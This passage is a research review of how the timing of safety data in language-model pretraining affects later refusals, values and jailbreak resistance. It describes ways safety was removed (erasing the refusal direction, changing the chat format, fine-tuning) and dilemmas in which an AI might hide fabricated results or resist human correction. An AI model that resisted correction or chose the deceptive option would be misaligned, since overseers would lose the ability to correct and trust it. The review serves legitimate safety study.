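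The best-controlled evidence comes from outside safety. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained them on music data, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry to see how much they forgot about music. In the first experiment, some models had also seen part of the music data during pretraining. The researchers trained every model on music until further training stopped helping, and all the models ended up about equally good at predicting music. After the chemistry fine-tuning, the models that had seen music data early had forgotten less. Testing the models before the chemistry fine-tuning would not have shown this difference, just as refusal tests did not show the differences between Maini and colleagues' models before the mathematics fine-tuning.

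In the second experiment, every model saw each piece of music data exactly once, and only the split between pretraining and post-training varied. Moving more of the data into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after post-training, but better at it after the chemistry fine-tuning. Timing therefore matters in itself, at least for this kind of learning. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is best to put some of the data in each stage. This agrees with *Beyond Safe Data*, where reflections worked best when used in both stages.

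Early exposure had similar benefits with instruction data and with a 1-billion-parameter model, although the researchers didn't repeat the equal-amount test in those settings. They measured how well the models predicted text and didn't test refusals. There is also much more to learn about music than about refusing.

In related experiments from March 2026, researchers mixed specialised text into the pretraining of 1-billion-parameter models, as 0.1% to 5% of the total, and then fine-tuned the models on the same text. The models with early exposure learned the subject slightly better, with about 1% to 2% lower loss, and forgot less general knowledge. They started fine-tuning closer to the goal, so they needed to change less. The models without early exposure could repeat the specialised text for as long as it helped, so a lack of practice doesn't explain the difference. However, the researchers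 did not go on to fine-tune the models on a different subject, so the experiments don't show that the specialised knowledge would last longer.

Feng and colleagues explain their results with the same kind of two-layer network that Springer and colleagues used, in which fine-tuning can't add features that are missing after pretraining. Without early exposure to the special task, the network never learns the features that matter only for that task. Post-training then has to adapt features that other tasks also use, and the next round of fine-tuning overwrites the changes. With early exposure, the network has separate features for the special task, and fine-tuning on something else doesn't change them.

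A small share of special-task data in pretraining can be enough for the network to learn a feature. If a feature has strength $\beta$ in the special task and this task makes up a share $\alpha$ of pretraining, the network learns it as though its strength were $\alpha\beta$. Suppose a network has trained long enough to learn features with strengths above 0.4. It would learn a feature of strength 50 even if the special task made up only 1% of pretraining, since $0.01 \times 50 = 0.5$. Nobody knows whether refusals in a real language model have separate features of this kind, or how strong they would be.

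The explanation also assumes that the later fine-tuning doesn't use those separate features. That may be true when a customer trains a model on mathematics or billing questions. But training on harmful answers changes the features that early exposure was meant to protect, so the theory gives no reason to expect them to survive. Consistent with this, Maini and colleagues' models kept much of their safety after fine-tuning on mathematics but lost most of it after training on harmful answers.

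## When in pretraining should safety be taught, and does this matter more as budgets grow?

Most attempts to teach safety during pretraining changed the amount of safety data along with its timing. Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing timing alone. In one, the best time to start depended on how the model generated its answers. In the other, teaching changed a model's choices in moral dilemmas only when it came early, and the difference between early and late teaching was much greater in the larger of two training runs.

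### Starting at 0%, 20%, 60% or never

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Their safety material, taken from Maini and colleagues, consisted of harmful web text rewritten with context, dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and warning tags in harmful passages. One model received this material from the first token. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the budget and received the safety material from then on. A fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

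After pretraining, the researchers gave every model the same instruction tuning, which included ordinary safety examples, and then trained it for one pass on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They tested the models at each stage, generating answers both by ordinary sampling and by tag-based generation, Maini and colleagues' method of discarding continuations likely to lead to a warning tag.

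The first and last of these schedules repeat recipes that Maini and colleagues had already compared. Sam and colleagues added the two in between. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, tag-based generation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
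| Attack text optimised against the model | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues' overall advice is to start early, which fits their results for models with tag-based generation, except under optimised attacks. With ordinary sampling, a model did best when it had first trained on safe text for a while. Timing mattered most after the mathematics fine-tuning, where starting at 0% also worked fairly well but waiting until 60% did not. Starting earlier hardly affected general ability or the refusal of harmless requests, although models using tag-based generation refused slightly more of these requests.

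A model that starts on safety material later also sees less of it. If the material was spread evenly, the model that started at 20% saw four fifths as much as the one that started at 0%, and the model that started at 60% saw two fifths as much. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that more material did not consistently make a model safer. This is a fair reply for 0% and 20%, since the model with less material did better under ordinary sampling. It doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount between 20% and 60%, where starting later and seeing less material would both be expected to hurt.

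The evidence that 20% is the best starting point is also weak. The error bars come from sampling answers five times, so they don't include variation between pretraining runs. All three models that received safety material kept training on it until the end, so the experiment compares starting times but doesn't show whether the effects of early safety training last once the material is removed.

Sam and colleagues hypothesise two explanations. A model that sees safety material before it has learned much about language may pick up crude rules, whereas one that sees it later can connect it to concepts it already has. On the other hand, a model may need as much practice as possible with the tags before its warnings become reliable. In support of the second explanation, simple classifiers separated safe from harmful text best in models that had seen the tags from the start. But if more practice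 makes the warnings more reliable, the 0% start should also have done best with tag-based generation under optimised attacks, and it did not.

The model whose safety data began 60% of the way through pretraining is the most relevant to the question of pretraining length. It had already been trained on 360 billion tokens, over 200 per parameter, before any safety material was introduced. If long pretraining made safety harder to learn, this model should have done badly throughout. Instead, it was among the safest with ordinary sampling, both as a base model and after instruction tuning, and fell behind only after the mathematics fine-tuning. If starting late does any harm, it therefore seems to be in making safety less durable, though the smaller amount of safety material could also explain the result.

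### The same reflections, early or late

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) kept the amount of safety material equal. For about 10% of the pretraining documents, another language model read the text up to a random point and wrote a short first-person comment on it, guided by a constitution of 35 articles on matters such as autonomy, manipulation and dangerous capabilities. These documents included everything that a classifier had rated harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. The comments, called reflections, averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

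Each reflection follows a special marker, and the same marker later opens the assistant's turn in conversation. The idea is that a language model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects some mixture of them to serve as the assistant. The reflections add one consistent, well-behaved character for post-training to select.

In the early version, reflections appeared throughout pretraining. In the late version, the model trained on ordinary text for 90% of the run, and all the reflections came in the final stage. A third version combined the two schedules, so every reflection appeared twice. Two comparison models had no reflections, and one of these also learned nothing from the harmful documents. All five models then trained on the same 300,000 example conversations, 10% of them about safety.

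The early and late versions trained on exactly the same tokens, counting only those that contribute to the loss. This comparison is much better controlled than those in earlier work, but the versions still differed in two ways. The late version's final stage took about 73,000 training steps instead of the usual 25,000, because each annotated document had its own training window. The learning rate was also falling to zero during that stage, whereas the early version trained on most of its reflections at the peak rate. If late reflections had less effect, the lower learning rate could be part of the reason.

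Minder and colleagues tested values with two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first, the model picks which of four actions agrees with the constitution, without seeing the constitution. In one question, a town wants more households to join a composting scheme. The right answer is to publish the real figures and let people decide, and the wrong ones include enrolling everyone automatically and shaming the households that haven't joined. The second set contains dilemmas for an AI system. In one, the AI discovers that someone fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report this or hide it so that patients keep the drug. Choosing the deceptive or otherwise risky option counts as misaligned. The training data never targeted these dilemmas.

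In a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, early reflections raised the score on the constitution questions from 55.2% to 66.7%, where guessing would give 25%. They also lowered the rate of risky choices by 18.2 percentage points. Late reflections barely helped on the constitution questions and did not reduce risky choices.

The improvement did not extend to every kind of risk. On dilemmas about accepting human correction, the ordinary model without reflections made the fewest risky choices. This category matters a great deal for safety because a model with firm values might resist people who try to change them.

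These results seem to conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, whose documents about well-behaved AI worked almost as well when added only in the last 1% of pretraining as when included throughout. The two projects differ in many ways, but the conflict may arise because Tice and colleagues wrote their documents around situations like those in their tests, while Minder and colleagues tested dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections. Late training may be enough to teach a model what to do in familiar situations, but broader generalisation may require mixing the lessons in throughout pretraining. Nobody has tested this by giving both kinds of material to the same model.

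### A difference that stays hidden until post-training

At the end of pretraining, the models with and without early reflections performed almost the same. The model with them scored 52.1% on the constitution questions and the other scored 49.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. The model with reflections also made risky choices at a rate only 2.8 points lower. The large gaps appeared after both models received identical post-training. Early exposure to music data had a similarly delayed effect in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

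The content of post-training also mattered. The example conversations came from the same generator and constitution as the reflections. When the researchers used the original answers to the same prompts instead, most of the benefit on the dilemmas disappeared. But familiarity with the generator's style can't explain why early reflections worked better than late ones, because the late version was trained on the same reflections more recently.

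Adding safety data in post-training did not make up for a lack of early reflections. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety data in the post-training conversations from none to 60%. The extra examples made the models harder to jailbreak, with most of the gain coming from the first 5%, but hardly changed their answers on the constitution questions or dilemmas. At every share, the models with early reflections did best on both the questions and the dilemmas.

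Before post-training, the late stage lowered the rate of risky choices from 67.1% to 56.9% in the model that had also received reflections earlier. It had little effect on the model that was seeing reflections for the first time. Both models had the same length of pretraining, so length alone can't explain the difference, which came from what each model had read earlier. This fits Feng and colleagues' theory about features that are missing after pretraining.

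### Does early placement matter more with a larger budget?

Minder and colleagues also ran the experiment on a smaller scale, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. On the risky dilemmas, the advantage of early over late reflections grew from about 4 points in the smaller run to 19 in the larger one. On the hardest third of the constitution questions, it grew from about 7 points to 14. On the full set of constitution questions, it stayed about the same.

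The researchers conclude that teaching safety early in pretraining becomes more valuable as the pretraining budget grows. But the larger run differed from the smaller one in several respects besides budget.

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.7 billion | 3 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 100 billion | 500 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 59 | 167 |
| Documents with reflections | 10 million | 51.4 million |
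| Network design | SmolLM2 | Similar to Llama 3.2 |

Any of these could have widened the gap. A larger network may be better at applying a principle to a new situation, and five times as many reflections give it more to learn from. The smaller models scored between 26% and 37% on the constitution questions, not far above guessing, so they may have understood the dilemmas too poorly to show their values, however early they learned them.

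The result is also hard to apply to pretraining length because a growing gap between early and late reflections could mean either that late reflections work less well after longer pretraining, or that they work as well as before and early ones work better. The comparison with the model that had no reflections helps to tell these apart. Subtracting the advantage of early reflections over late ones from their advantage over no reflections gives the effect of late reflections alone.

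| Test and run | Early better than none by | Early better than late by | Late better than none by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky dilemmas, smaller run | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Risky dilemmas, larger run | 18 | 19 | −1 |
| Hard constitution questions, smaller run | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Hard constitution questions, larger run | 18 | 14 | +4 |

All figures are in percentage points. Those in the last column are differences between rounded numbers, so a point or two there means little. Late reflections did no worse in the larger run, and they may have done slightly better on the hard questions. Nearly all the growth came from the early reflections.

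The experiment therefore supports the claim that teaching safety early helps more at larger scale. It provides no evidence that values taught late become shallower after longer pretraining, but it is a poor test of that idea because late reflections had no measurable benefit in the smaller run for longer pretraining to reduce.

Jailbreaks are a better test for such a reduction because late reflections did help against them. Minder and colleagues used eight sets of attacks and counted an attack as successful if any of five answers was harmful. Models with late reflections resisted these attacks as well as those with early ones, or slightly better, and this difference hardly changed between the two runs. The advantage of early reflections over none was also about the same in both. Teaching resistance late therefore seems to have worked about as well after 450 billion tokens as after 90 billion,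 although the longer run also used a larger model and more reflections.

The team's view of how the timing of reflections affects jailbreak resistance changed as their tests improved. An earlier post by Minder, Moskvoretskii, Singhal and colleagues (2026), also titled *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, covered only the smaller models and favoured early reflections, which had cut average attack success by 63%, to 1.7%. A reader pointed out that the gap between early and late reflections was within the margin of error and came mainly from one set of attacks. The researchers agreed that the tests were too easy to show a difference between the models. In later tests with stronger attacks, the early models' advantage over the late ones disappeared.

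The dilemma results could change in the same way. The published margins of error cover variation between test questions but not between training runs, and each version was trained only once at each size. A gap of 19 points is probably too large to come from chance variation between runs. But the growth in the gap from 4 to 19 points depends on four runs, two of which used models that could barely do the test.

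### Values that outlast refusals

Minder and colleagues then tried to break the models' safety in two ways. They erased the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had identified, and in a separate test they replaced the usual conversation format with a plain exchange between "User" and "Assistant". Both changes removed most refusals in every model, and refusals fell most in the models with reflections. General ability changed by at most 3 points.

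The models' answers on values held up better than their refusals. With either change, the models with early reflections still chose the constitution's answer more often than the other models and made fewer risky choices. Erasing the refusal direction weakened their values somewhat, while changing the format had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that values lie deeper in the model than refusals do.

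Another of their experiments shows that some specific knowledge does carry over from pretraining. The example conversations cite articles of the constitution by number. For five articles, the researchers removed every conversation that cited the article, repeated the post-training, and gave the model prompts to which the article applied. The model with early reflections still cited the missing articles at 21% of the usual rate, while the model without reflections never cited them. The assistant could only have learned these citations in pretraining, though citing an article is easier than acting on it.

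The contrast between values and refusals is less clear because Minder and colleagues measured the two differently. For values, they compared the probabilities a model gave to fixed options, since models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer dilemmas freely. For refusals, they read what the model wrote. Joshi and colleagues found that fixed-option scores stay fairly stable during fine-tuning even when written answers get worse. A model could therefore give the honest option a higher probability and still write something dishonest when asked to act.

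The attack targeted refusals, so we know only that these values survived an attack on something else. Nobody has looked for a direction in the activations that controls the values and tried to erase it.

### Chemistry lessons and the replay of safety data

Ordinary fine-tuning is a fairer comparison because it doesn't target values or refusals. Minder and colleagues trained each finished model on 60,000 examples from a chemistry education dataset. Before this training, direct requests for harmful content, without a jailbreak, succeeded about 2% of the time. Afterward, they succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. Early reflections gave no clear protection.

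Values also weakened in every model, but the models with early reflections kept their lead. The chemistry training had made the models worse at answering with a single letter, which made the loss of values look larger than it was. With the usual prompt, the model with early reflections fell from 66.7% to 40.1% on the constitution questions. When the researchers started its reply with words such as "The best course of action is option", it scored about 55%. More than half of the apparent loss therefore came from difficulty with the answer format, and the true loss was closer to 11 points.

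The refusal results differ from those of Maini and colleagues, whose early safety data roughly halved attack success after mathematics fine-tuning, even without tags. Their pretraining data contained actual refusals, whereas the reflections comment on a text without refusing a request. This could explain why only Maini and colleagues' models kept more of their refusals. However, a smaller model became easier to jailbreak when Minder and colleagues replaced the reflections with reasons for refusing. They did not report whether its refusals lasted longer under further training, which the comparison requires.

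Replay, a standard way of preventing catastrophic forgetting, worked for every model. To do this, the researchers mixed 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training data into the chemistry set, equal to 5% of the set's size. Direct attack success stayed at about 2%, and the models kept most of their performance on the values tests.

Replay worked just as well on refusals in the model trained without any reflections. Teaching refusals early in pretraining may therefore add little if the customer is willing to include a few safety examples in fine-tuning, or if the fine-tuning service adds them automatically. Early teaching could matter more when the customer leaves these examples out, but in that case early reflections failed to protect refusals. The argument for early teaching is stronger for values, which post-training safety examples did not improve much at any dose.

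Minder and colleagues used no reinforcement learning and did not fine-tune their models on harmful answers. They name reinforcement learning as an open problem and cite OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) as evidence that it can erode alignment. That paper examines whether alignment data added late in pretraining still affects frontier models after they have been trained to reason.

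### Is there a critical period for values?

Animals that lack normal vision early in life may never see properly, even if the cause is later removed. Biologists call this early stage a critical period. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2019) described a similar effect in image classifiers. Networks that trained on blurred pictures for too long at the start never fully caught up after switching to sharp ones. Minder and colleagues suggest that the timing effects in language models might resemble this.

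The analogy to a critical period fits refusals badly. Sam and colleagues' models could go without the safety material for the first 20% of pretraining and end up safer under ordinary sampling, and late reflections were enough to make Minder and colleagues' models resist jailbreaks. The analogy fits values better, since the late reflections had almost no effect on the models' responses to the dilemmas. But an experiment with only two placements can't show when a critical period ends. The late reflections might have had so little effect because the model was too far into training, because the learning rate was falling, or because the reflections came in one block instead of alongside varied text.

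Minder and colleagues have released their pretraining checkpoints, so researchers could test directly whether longer pretraining makes values harder to teach. Because the learning rate was constant for most of the run, they could take the model trained without reflections after, say, 100, 250 and 450 billion tokens and train each copy on the same reflections, at the same learning rate and for the same number of steps. If the later copies learned less, longer pretraining would be making values harder to teach. But even the last copy would have had only about 150 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500, so a null result would be weak evidence about the most heavily overtrained models.
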